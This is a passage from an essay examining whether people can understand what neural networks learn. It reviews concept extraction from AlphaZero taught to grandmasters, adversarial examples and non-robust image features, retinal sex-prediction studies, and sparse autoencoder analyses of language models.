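The readable rules for pawn endings used ideas that chess experts already had. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with none of those ideas, only random weights and the rules of chess. It trained only on games against itself and became stronger than any human player. Anything it discovered that people did not know is a good test of premise 3, because researchers can try to teach it to them.

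AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and estimates how promising each move is and who will probably win. A search then uses these estimates to explore possible continuations before the program moves.

### Human ideas in a self-taught network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022) looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. They wrote short programs that compute 116 concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and added the quantities Stockfish uses to evaluate a position. For each concept they trained a linear probe, which predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the activity in one layer. The board position determines the concept, so the probe tests only whether the concept is easy to read off from the network's activity.

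Many concepts were hard to read from the raw input or the untrained network, but much easier to read from the network after about 32,000 training steps. The values the network gave the pieces also came to roughly match those chess players use. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between versions from different stages of training. In his view, the program first learned what the pieces are worth and later how to judge attacks on the king.

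AlphaZero rediscovered a good deal of human chess, but probably not in the way humans developed it. Early recorded human games nearly all began with the same move, and players gradually adopted others. AlphaZero began by treating all 20 first moves about equally and narrowed them down. Its results also varied between training runs. In a well-known opening where many players consider two replies equally good, some runs produced a strong preference for one reply and some for the other, so part of what a network learns may be particular to its training run.

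AlphaZero's later layers are harder to interpret. McGrath and colleagues used an automatic method to find recurring patterns of activity, and most of those in the later layers remained unexplained. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its tests detected human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. The paper describes the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". That description is stronger than the figures justify, because a layer may hold a familiar concept in a form that the tests miss, or may help select a move instead of representing the position.

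### Extracting a concept from the network

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They released a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in 2023.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in one layer of the network. In practice a direction is a list of weights, one for each unit in the layer. Multiplying each unit's activity by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept. They found these directions as follows:

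1. They took two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and collected positions in which the two preferred different moves. Such positions are likely to involve something the program learned late.
2. They ran the search on each position and recorded the line of play it chose and some inferior lines it had considered.
3. They computed the smallest list of weights that scores the chosen line at least as high as the inferior lines, move by move.

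Let *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> be the layer's activity after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> its activity after *t* moves of an inferior one. The direction *v* is the solution to

minimise ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> such that *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for every *t* up to *T*,

where ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the sizes of the weights and *T* is the length of the line. (A list of zeros also satisfies the inequalities, so the calculation has to exclude it.) Keeping the sum small sets most weights to zero, which is meant to leave out anything irrelevant to the concept. If the point of a plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

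To choose which layers to search, Schut and colleagues fed positions from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games into the network and counted the independent directions that each layer's activity covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The raw positions showed no such difference, so the greater variety arose inside the network. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack, but an extra direction may not correspond to an idea that anyone could use.

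### Filtering for teachability and novelty

This procedure produces many directions, and some apply to only one position or match ideas people already have. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered them twice.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each direction, the researchers collected examples of the concept by searching for other positions in which that direction also scored AlphaZero's chosen line above an inferior one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of the examples. It trained to imitate the finished program on some of the examples and was then tested on the rest.

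Control students, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less. In the cases shown, 50 passes through a small set of examples of a concept raised the student to a level that ordinary training would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps to reach. But students trained on a concept also got better at random positions, so some of what they learned was probably general chess skill.

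This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to their rule for choosing the student, so the removed concepts may include some that were unsuitable for the test as well as some that a student failed to learn.

The second filter tested for novelty by reconstructing each concept's direction twice, once from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and once from the same number of main directions in human games. A concept passed only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games had the smaller error for every number of directions used. This filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 18 in every 1,000 of the original candidates.

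Passing the second filter shows that an idea fits the patterns of AlphaZero's games better than those of grandmasters' games. It does not prove that the idea is new to people, since players may know of an idea that they rarely use.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. No two players studied the same set of concepts.

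In the first phase, the players looked for the best continuation in each puzzle. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's solutions. In the third, they worked on new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or third phase. Nobody described the concepts to the players or told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

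| Player | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16.)

All four players improved, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the article. Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, about a seventh of the gain. That standard error is hard to reconcile with their counts. Even the smallest spread that fits the counts gives a standard error of about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 times its standard error. The improvement is probably not just luck,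 but the evidence for that isn't overwhelming.

Schut and colleagues also report no control group for the grandmasters. The student networks had one, and the human equivalent would have been other grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the particular concepts. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player may simply learn to distrust the natural move, and that alone could raise the score. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with grandmasters, who routinely look for unobvious moves. The third-phase puzzles may also have been easier by chance. The researchers present the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

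### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

In one puzzle that shows what the players had to learn, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster puts a bishop on e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays the bishop to g5 instead. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose.

White loses nothing by this, although it looks like a waste of time. The position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is now on h6.

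The pawn matters five moves later. After some exchanges in the centre, Black moves a knight to g4 and leaves White's queen open to capture by a bishop. AlphaZero takes the knight, lets the bishop capture the queen, and then recaptures the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up 9 points for 6. White has no immediate checkmate and continues to bring out pieces. White still stands better because the pawn on h6 makes Black's king vulnerable, and would have a losing position without it.

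A player who follows this can say why the bishop goes to g5 and when the sacrifice would fail, which is the highest grade of understanding for this one position. Every strong player knows how to provoke a weakness and has seen queen sacrifices, but seeing the two combined surprised the grandmaster.

A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move to d2, and one continuation prepares a pawn advance to b4 that opens lines near White's own king. The grandmaster missed this too. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the player called the queen move "useful", partly because it keeps a knight out of e4 and protects f4, but called the b-pawn plan "not natural". The player's score on new puzzles for this concept rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4.

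In other comments, players called some of the ideas clever or new, and one described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". They also found the puzzles very complicated, even with the solutions in front of them.

### Learning a concept without a name for it

It is hard to say what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept is about using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term or preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. That describes a great deal of good chess, and a student who had only this description would be unlikely to find the bishop move. Schut and colleagues admit that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts and that the common element may not be clear.

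The researchers also compared the concept's direction with those of concepts that people had already labelled, and found that it was connected with gaining space and recapturing pieces. These connections relate the concept to familiar ideas but don't define it.

If the grandmaster did learn the concept, people can learn a concept before anyone can name or describe it. People learn to recognise tables in much the same way, and chess teachers commonly use sets of puzzles on one theme.

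This is awkward for the argument because premise 3 is about descriptions, and the grandmasters never received one. Someone who learns only from examples may, like the machine, be able to find the move but unable to state the rule behind it. The scores measure only how well the players could predict AlphaZero's choices, which is the weakest grade of understanding. The players' comments show a better understanding of particular positions, but neither they nor the researchers could state a rule for recognizing the concept in a new position.

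### Learning from machines in Go

Professional Go players have been learning from machines on a much larger scale since 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, and Schut and colleagues use it as their main example of knowledge that only a machine had.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects accounts of AI systems doing unexpected things, cites a 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues as evidence that superhuman programs have improved human play. The researchers used a strong program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. Players' decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more new moves, and these became more likely to be good.

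In 2025, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues reported on about 750,000 moves by professional Go players, made before and after a strong Go program became publicly available. Play improved most early in the game, and younger players improved more than older ones.

These studies have far more data than four grandmasters could provide, and they measure performance in real games, but they don't isolate any concept. Also, memorising helps most in the opening, where the same positions keep coming up, so a player could copy many of the program's moves there without knowing why they are good. The chess study handles this problem better because its final puzzles were new to the players.

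### How much of the network people could learn

If the grandmasters' improvement is real, it gives the optimist valuable evidence that people can learn, from a handful of examples, at least some ideas that a machine found without human examples and that are rare or absent in human games.

The study does not measure what share of AlphaZero's knowledge is like this. Its search covered only concepts that correspond to a single direction in a layer, with few nonzero weights, and that explain a plan by themselves. It would have missed an idea stored in a more complicated form, or a plan that depends on many ideas at once. The teachability filter then removed nearly all the concepts the search found. The grandmasters saw a small selection of those that remained, so their success on 8 of 13 concepts cannot be generalized to the rest of the network.

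The filter is also a poor guide to what people can learn. The student was an earlier version of the same program, with the same architecture and much of the same training. It may have easily picked up concepts that a person would never grasp, and failed on some that a grandmaster could learn, since a person can reason about an example instead of only imitating the answer.

The five concepts on which the players did not improve do not show that any concept is beyond human understanding either. The players had limited time and about four examples of each concept, and they could not try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it would refute them. Schut and colleagues propose adding that kind of exchange to future studies, which would let players find out when a plan stops working.

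## Image patterns that classifiers use and people do not see

The grandmasters could see every piece on the board, even if nobody could say what AlphaZero's puzzles had in common. Image classifiers, however, can rely on patterns that people do not notice. If such a pattern reliably predicts what a photograph shows, it is a regularity, and premise 3 implies that people could come to understand it.

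### Pandas and gibbons

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) describes how researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, yet a network labelled the altered photograph a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. An input altered to make a network fail is called an adversarial example. To find the alteration, a program calculates how the network's scores would change if each pixel were slightly brighter or darker, then brightens or darkens every pixel a little, choosing whichever change makes the network more likely to fail.

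An image altered to fool one network often gets the same wrong label from networks with different weights and training data. Many researchers blamed such errors on overfitting, in which a network picks up accidental details of its training set that mean nothing in other photographs. But these networks should have picked up different accidental details, so overfitting doesn't easily explain why they make the same errors.

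*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers another explanation, which is that the alterations work because they change patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs.

### Robust and non-robust features

Their definitions cover the simplest case, with two classes. Let *x* be an image and *y* its true label, which is +1 or −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled so that over all images it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

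E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ* for some *ρ* > 0.

Let Δ(*x*) be the set of small changes *δ* that an attacker may make to the image. A useful feature is robust if it still tends to agree with the label after the attacker has picked the worst change for each image:

E[inf<sub>*δ* ∈ Δ(*x*)</sub> *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ* for some *γ* > 0,

where "inf" means the lowest value the attacker can reach. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

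A feature can be both very useful and very fragile. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that each number is on average 0.02 standard deviations above the midpoint for frogs and 0.02 below it for trucks, and that the numbers vary independently. One number alone gives the right class only 50.8 per cent of the time. The sum of all 3,072 gives the right class 87 per cent of the time, and *ρ* is about 0.74. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.04 standard deviations toward the other class changes *ρ* to −0.74, and the sum is then right only 13 per cent of the time. If one standard deviation is about 60 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, that shift is between two and three levels. Real pixels are not independent and networks use more complicated features than a sum, but the arithmetic shows that many weak clues can combine into a useful feature that people do not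 see.

Ordinary training adjusts a network only to reduce its errors, so it does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features. It does not favor a cat's ears over anything else that predicts "cat" equally well.

### Learning from photographs that look mislabelled

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features should be useful. They chose a new label for each photograph at random and altered the photograph slightly until a standard network gave it that label. A photograph of a frog might now be labelled "truck" but still look exactly like a frog. They then trained a new network on the altered photographs with their new labels and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

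In a second version, the new labels followed a fixed rule, so that all the photographs of one class got the label of another. If the rule changes "cat" to "dog", every visible sign of a cat is paired with the label "dog". A network that learned from what people can see would get nearly every test photograph wrong.

Ilyas and colleagues report these accuracies on ordinary test photographs:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, reduced to a few broad categories |
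|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, the second training set looks just like the randomly labeled one that Zhang and colleagues used. But a network trained on the second set did better on new photographs than one trained on the randomly labeled set, which did no better than guessing. The almost invisible alterations account for the difference, so they must contain information that also applies to unaltered photographs.

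Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, building images that kept only the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. Networks trained on these images in the ordinary way were much harder to fool, although, as Buckner notes, they were less accurate on ordinary photographs. Lower accuracy would be expected if the images had lost some useful information.

### Replies from other researchers

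The online journal *Distill* published six comments on these experiments in 2019, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). Gabriel Goh pointed out that the alterations could make visible features weakly predictive of the random labels. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a small alteration can move it by 0.1 towards the new label. The feature has no connection with the random labels before the alterations but a weak one afterwards, and a network could learn from it. Some of the 63.3 per cent may therefore come from visible features. The 43.7 per cent can't be explained this way, because under the fixed rule a network that relied on visible features would choose the wrong class.

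Eric Wallace argued that the new network copies the old one, which had learned from correct labels. Engstrom and colleagues mostly agree, but reply that the copy could not work on new photographs unless the features it copied also worked on them. Their reply seems right. It concerns what the information in the training set is about, while Wallace's point explains how it got there.

Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not fool other networks, and from which a new network learns nothing of general use. Engstrom and colleagues accept that these examples are just bugs. They claim only that useful non-robust features exist and cause some adversarial examples.

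The experiments support premise 1, since the networks had picked up a regularity. They also give an example of one that people had overlooked in photographs they had been looking at for years.

### Lens flares and migraines

Researchers had mostly argued about whether the patterns are real signals or random noise. Buckner adds a third possibility, that some are artefacts, which arise from an interaction between the world and the instrument or process that records it. A lens flare carries information about where the light is coming from, but the streak is not in the scene. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine. The jagged shapes he saw predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but they were not part of the forest.

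If non-robust features are artefacts, the regularity is partly in the learner, and a person would need to grasp it to understand the network but not to understand frogs and trucks.

Buckner leaves open the possibility that the features are real patterns rather than artefacts. Some birds have four kinds of colour-detecting cell, where most people have three, and may see a real pattern in plumage that looks plain to us. Buckner suggests, following the philosopher W. V. Quine, that people find certain features natural because noticing them helped their ancestors to survive. People need not have evolved to notice every feature that is useful for prediction.

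He proposes two main ways to tell the cases apart. The first is to look for the same feature with very different methods, since an artefact of one method should not appear with the others. The second is to intervene, since changing a real cause changes its effects, whereas taking migraine medicine changes nothing about the forest.

Ilyas and colleagues have some evidence of the first kind. They trained five architectures on the set with the fixed rule, using alterations made for just one of them. The architectures that learned most from this set were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network. This suggests that different networks pick up similar features, so the features are probably not specific to one architecture. But the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so a pattern that comes from how people chose, shrank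 or compressed the pictures would pass this test just as easily as one that comes from the objects in them.

### Crowded representations

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the source of the features inside the network. They start from the idea that a network can represent more features than it has units through superposition, in which each feature has its own pattern of activity across many units. The patterns overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This normally does little harm because few features are active at once. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, and the overlaps add up to a large false signal for the feature under attack.

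They tested this on very small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The more features a network packed in, the easier it generally was to attack. Training the networks on attacked examples made them more robust, and they packed in fewer features. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. The results were consistent with those from the small networks, but they don't show that superposition makes real classifiers vulnerable.

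Gorton and Lewis think superposition could also explain why networks learn from photographs that look mislabelled, because the alterations contain mixtures of features that are useful in themselves. This would support the view that people could in principle understand anything a learner acquires, since a person might be able to name each feature and only the mixture would look like noise. But the explanation is incomplete. They describe the features in the mixture as unrelated to the target except that their patterns overlap with it. If an alteration towards "cat" consists of features unrelated to cats, it is not obvious why a new network with different overlaps should learn from it to recognise real cats.

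Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of small network to test which features it drops when it becomes robust. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong, to represent robust features, and 70 were weak, to represent non-robust ones. In all four reported settings, networks trained on attacked examples dropped exactly the 70 weak features. Ordinary training dropped none in two of those settings.

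This result follows almost directly from the set-up. A strong feature could be as large as 6, and a weak one never exceeded 0.2. The attacker could change the whole input by roughly 1 or slightly more, which was enough to erase or reverse any weak feature. Elimadi also acknowledges that these networks are far simpler than real classifiers. Still, his model shows that a feature can be non-robust without being obscure, since every feature in it, weak or strong, is a single number in the input.

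### Small changes also sway people

People may not be completely blind to these patterns. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed volunteers two copies of the same picture side by side, for as long as they liked. In one experiment with 389 people, the researchers altered one copy of a picture of, say, an omelette so that networks would classify it as a cat, and the other so that networks would classify it as a truck. They asked volunteers which copy looked more like a cat and, in other rounds, which looked more like a truck.

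When images were changed by at most 2 levels on the scale from 0 to 255, people made the choice the alteration was designed to produce 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A network that the researchers had not used to make the alterations made that choice 85.3 per cent of the time. These scores are equivalent to identifying the intended choice in 4 per cent and about 71 per cent of cases, respectively, and guessing in the rest. The effect on people was small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it grew with larger changes.

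Earlier evidence was mixed. In one study, people often guessed correctly which labels networks would give to adversarial images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that such agreement was weak, depended on which images and answers the experimenters offered, and fell to near chance with controls for those choices. Veerabadran and colleagues avoided some of these problems by asking two opposite questions about the same pair of pictures, because a preference for the clearer or less distorted copy can't produce the right answer to both.

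They conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Part of the effect may have a more ordinary cause, faint outlines that people could see and name if the outlines were stronger. In a further experiment, people preferred alterations made with a type of network whose changes tend to follow the edges in a picture, and this preference was somewhat stronger when the edges were stronger.

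A person whose choices shift by 2 percentage points does not understand the pattern. They do not know that anything has influenced them, and they could not use the pattern to predict what a network will do. But the result is evidence against the idea that human vision filters these patterns out.

### Men's and women's eyes

People made more progress with photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors examine these photographs all the time but did not know that they could reveal the patient's sex. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017; published in a journal in 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained a network at Google that could identify it.

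*Learning from small data* (2023) reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97. Given a man's photograph and a woman's, both picked at random, the network ranks them correctly 97 per cent of the time. If its scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, it would classify about 91 per cent of single photographs correctly.

The result puzzled eye specialists, and Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) wrote that nobody had yet replicated it. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) describes a model that doctors built without writing any code. They trained it on 84,743 photographs from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Its AUC was 0.93, and it correctly identified the sex in 86.5 per cent of photographs from the same source and 78.6 per cent of 252 photographs from an eye hospital.

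Most of this fall in accuracy seems to be due to disease affecting the fovea, the small central area that gives sharp vision, rather than to the model having learned something specific to the Biobank's photographs. On healthy eyes from the hospital, the model was 85.4 per cent accurate, almost as good as before, but its accuracy was 69.4 per cent when the fovea was diseased. This also suggests that the model's predictions depend partly on the fovea.

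### Teaching doctors what to look for

Knowing that a network can do a task does not tell us how it does it. Heat maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer, but they do not identify which features of those parts matter. In this case they highlighted the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), the central area and the blood vessels. Ilanchezian and colleagues (2021) judged this evidence inconclusive.

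Instead of using the network, Yamashita and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, had people measure properties such as the colour beside the optic disc, how oval the disc is, and the course and angle of the arteries. A simple formula combining these measurements correctly identified the sex of the person photographed 77.9 per cent of the time.

Parsa Delavari and colleagues at the University of British Columbia started from a network instead. According to Delavari (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, they used 4,746 photographs to train and test it. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, then proceeded as follows:

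1. They studied heat maps and similar pictures of what affected the network's answers, and wrote down 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes.
2. They measured all 14 in a separate set of photographs. Nine showed a significant difference.
3. They measured those nine again in another new set, and five held up.

The blood vessels in men's retinas were longer in total than those in women's, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men. Testing the guesses twice on new photographs matters because one or two of the 14 could easily look right by chance.

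Finally, they taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who were not experts. VCHRI's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), an account from a Vancouver research institute, reports that both groups averaged 50 per cent before the short training and about 66 per cent afterwards. The ophthalmologists' years of looking at retinas had apparently not helped them before the training. By the same calculation as before, someone who could tell in about a third of cases and guessed in the rest would score about 66 per cent.

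Ipek Oruç, who led the work, takes the gap between 66 and 100 per cent as a sign that people have more differences to discover. That is likely, but the score alone does not show it. Men's and women's eyes may be so similar that nobody could reach 100 per cent, and people may be less consistent than a formula in using the differences they already know.

These results meet Buckner's first test quite well. Yamashita's group measured photographs directly and Delavari's group began with a network, yet both found differences in colour around the optic disc. Both also found differences in the upper outer part of the retina, but Yamashita's group used the angle of an artery there, while Delavari's group found that blood vessels covered more of the area in men. Other explanations are still possible, for instance that the men and women in a collection differ in age or health. Delavari, Ozturan and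 colleagues (2025) guarded against this in a later study of diabetic eye disease, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, by matching the men and women for age, ethnicity and severity of the disease.

The doctors learned mainly how men's and women's eyes differ. The five differences are real properties of the eyes in the photographs, but that does not prove that the network uses them. One could test this by lightening the area around the disc in men's photographs and seeing whether the network's answers change. Poplin's network may also have relied on different cues, since it had learned from vastly more photographs. A doctor who knows that men's eyes are darker around the disc can state a rule, but still needs anatomy to explain why it holds.

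### Whether a formula counts as a concept

People can now name and measure parts of the retinal pattern. Researchers can calculate a non-robust feature for any ordinary photograph, strengthen it, reverse it, and build a training set from it. They can often predict that it will fool a network they have never examined. But they can't describe it in words, as they can with a retinal feature such as "darker around the optic disc".

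Ilyas and colleagues define non-robust features by how easily an attacker can reverse them, and the definition doesn't mention understanding. Yet they describe these features as incomprehensible to humans, and infer that no explanation of a network that relies on them can be both faithful and meaningful to people. Suppose a faulty camera always gave the top left pixel an even brightness value in pictures of cats and an odd one in pictures of dogs. This feature would be useful, and an attacker could reverse it by changing the pixel's brightness by one level. Nobody could see the feature, but one sentence is enough to describe it completely.

 

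People therefore do not need to see a pattern to understand it. Some birds see colours that people cannot, but a physicist can measure the light that feathers reflect and work out which feathers those birds could tell apart.

A formula for a feature is not automatically a concept. A network's weights give an exact formula for every feature the network uses, but a formula with millions of numbers is the kind of full trace that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a straightforward explanation. On the strong reading of "in principle", a mathematical description counts as a concept only if a person can take it in as a whole and use it to reason about new cases.

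Ilyas and colleagues analyse one situation that passes this test, in which the examples of each class are normally distributed. Suppose two species of beetle differ by 2 grams in average weight, with a standard deviation of 1 gram, and by 0.2 millimetres in the average width of one joint, with a standard deviation of 0.05 millimetres. Weight alone identifies the species 84 per cent of the time, and joint width alone does so 98 per cent of the time. The best classifier weights each measurement by the difference between the species' averages divided by the variance, so it relies heavily on the joint. Filing 0.2 millimetres off the joint of a typical beetle from the wider-jointed species therefore makes the classifier mistake it for the other species. Anyone who knows what variance is can see why joint width is so useful to the classifier and why such a small change to it causes an error.

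Nobody has given a comparably short account of the non-robust features in photographs of frogs and trucks, though some work has begun to describe such features. In the *Distill* discussion, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that networks can learn to classify images from only their finest detail, which looks meaningless to people. Goh made pictures of some non-robust features in very simple models. People understand the concept of fine detail, but it is far too broad to explain why a particular alteration makes a classifier label an image "truck".

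The retinal work is encouraging for an optimist, because within a few years specialists went from not knowing that a pattern existed to naming several parts of it. But it helped that anatomists had already named the vessels, the disc and the fovea. Delavari's method also depends on a person looking at the heat maps and putting a guess into words, so it can only find differences that someone can already describe. Whatever else the networks use to tell men's eyes from women's may be harder to describe than the five differences people found first.

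## Language model features without a human name

Unlike Delavari's group, researchers who study large language models can search for features before anyone has put them into words. Their results give a rough idea of how much people can now describe of what these models have learned.

### Dictionaries of features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number usually responds to several unrelated things, possibly because of the superposition that Gorton and Lewis studied.

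A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, simpler network that tries to undo this mixing. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the usual design. The SAE has a dictionary of *m* fixed patterns, *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>m</sub>, and rebuilds each activation *x* as a weighted sum of them:

*x̂* = *z*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + … + *z*<sub>m</sub>*d*<sub>m</sub> + *b*,

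where *b* is a constant and the weights *z* are never negative. Training adjusts the patterns, and the rule that computes the weights, to make

‖*x* − *x̂*‖<sup>2</sup> + *λ*(*z*<sub>1</sub> + … + *z*<sub>m</sub>)

as small as possible on average. The first part is the error. The second part pushes most of the weights to zero, so that each activation uses only a few patterns. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 patterns, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time.

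Each pattern is a candidate feature. To name it, a person or another language model reads the passages where the feature is most active and looks for something they have in common. Early SAEs found features for DNA sequences and legal language. Describing an activation can therefore fail either because the SAE doesn't reproduce the activation or because nobody can say what its patterns stand for.

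### The unexplained share

The standard measure of the first step is the fraction of variance unexplained,

E‖*x* − *x̂*‖<sup>2</sup> / E‖*x* − *x̄*‖<sup>2</sup>,

where *x̄* is the average activation. It is 0 if the SAE reproduces every activation perfectly, and 1 if it does no better than giving the average every time.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error left when sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct a model's activations. A linear formula could predict about half of this error from the activation. That half probably includes features that a larger dictionary would pick up. In the middle layers they examined, the other half stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active patterns did not change. When they trained new SAEs on it, the resulting features were harder to interpret. If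 the trend continues, larger dictionaries of this kind will never explain everything. But Engels and colleagues could reduce this part of the error by using SAEs from earlier layers, so some of it reflects the method rather than a limit on what anyone could describe.

Two years later, the unexplained share was still large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that Google's published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B left between 6 and 53 per cent of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports somewhat better figures for several models, with its SAEs recovering more than 70 per cent of the squared size of the activations at every layer and more than 80 per cent at most layers. But this calculation does not subtract the average activation, and it leaves out a few tokens whose activations are ten to a hundred times larger than the rest.

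Such tokens can make an SAE look much better than it is. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these tokens can put up to 99.9 per cent of the variance in a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well then scores almost perfectly, whatever else it does. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed a third of the roughly 0.11 per cent that lay outside the dominant direction. Across the models compared this way, their SAEs failed to explain 12 to 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction. Their dictionaries were quite small, so larger ones would probably do better.

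### Whether the features are really there

Even the part of an activation that an SAE reproduces may not consist of features the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from known patterns. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding together about 20 of 3,200 patterns, some much more common than others. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active patterns. All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true patterns, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The SAEs found the most common patterns and missed nearly all the rare ones.

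On real models, they instead compared normally trained SAEs with SAEs whose patterns had to stay within about 37 degrees of random starting points. The normal SAEs scored 0.90 on an automatic test of interpretability, and the restricted ones scored 0.87. Apparently a feature can get a convincing label even if training could do little to change it. But the restriction still let training determine up to 36 per cent of a pattern's squared length, so the restricted SAEs were far from random and the result is less damaging than it first appears.

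Dictionaries also differ between training runs. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs several times on the same activations from different random starting points. In the most affected models, about 47 of the 50 features that seemed most important to the model had no match in another run. This was largely because an SAE can build the dominant direction from many different combinations of patterns. When they removed that direction before training, 73 to 99.5 per cent of the top 50 features had a match, but only 44 to 68 per cent of the whole dictionary did. A feature that appears in one run but not the next may be an artefact of the SAE, like the lens flare in Buckner's example, with no concept behind it for people to name.

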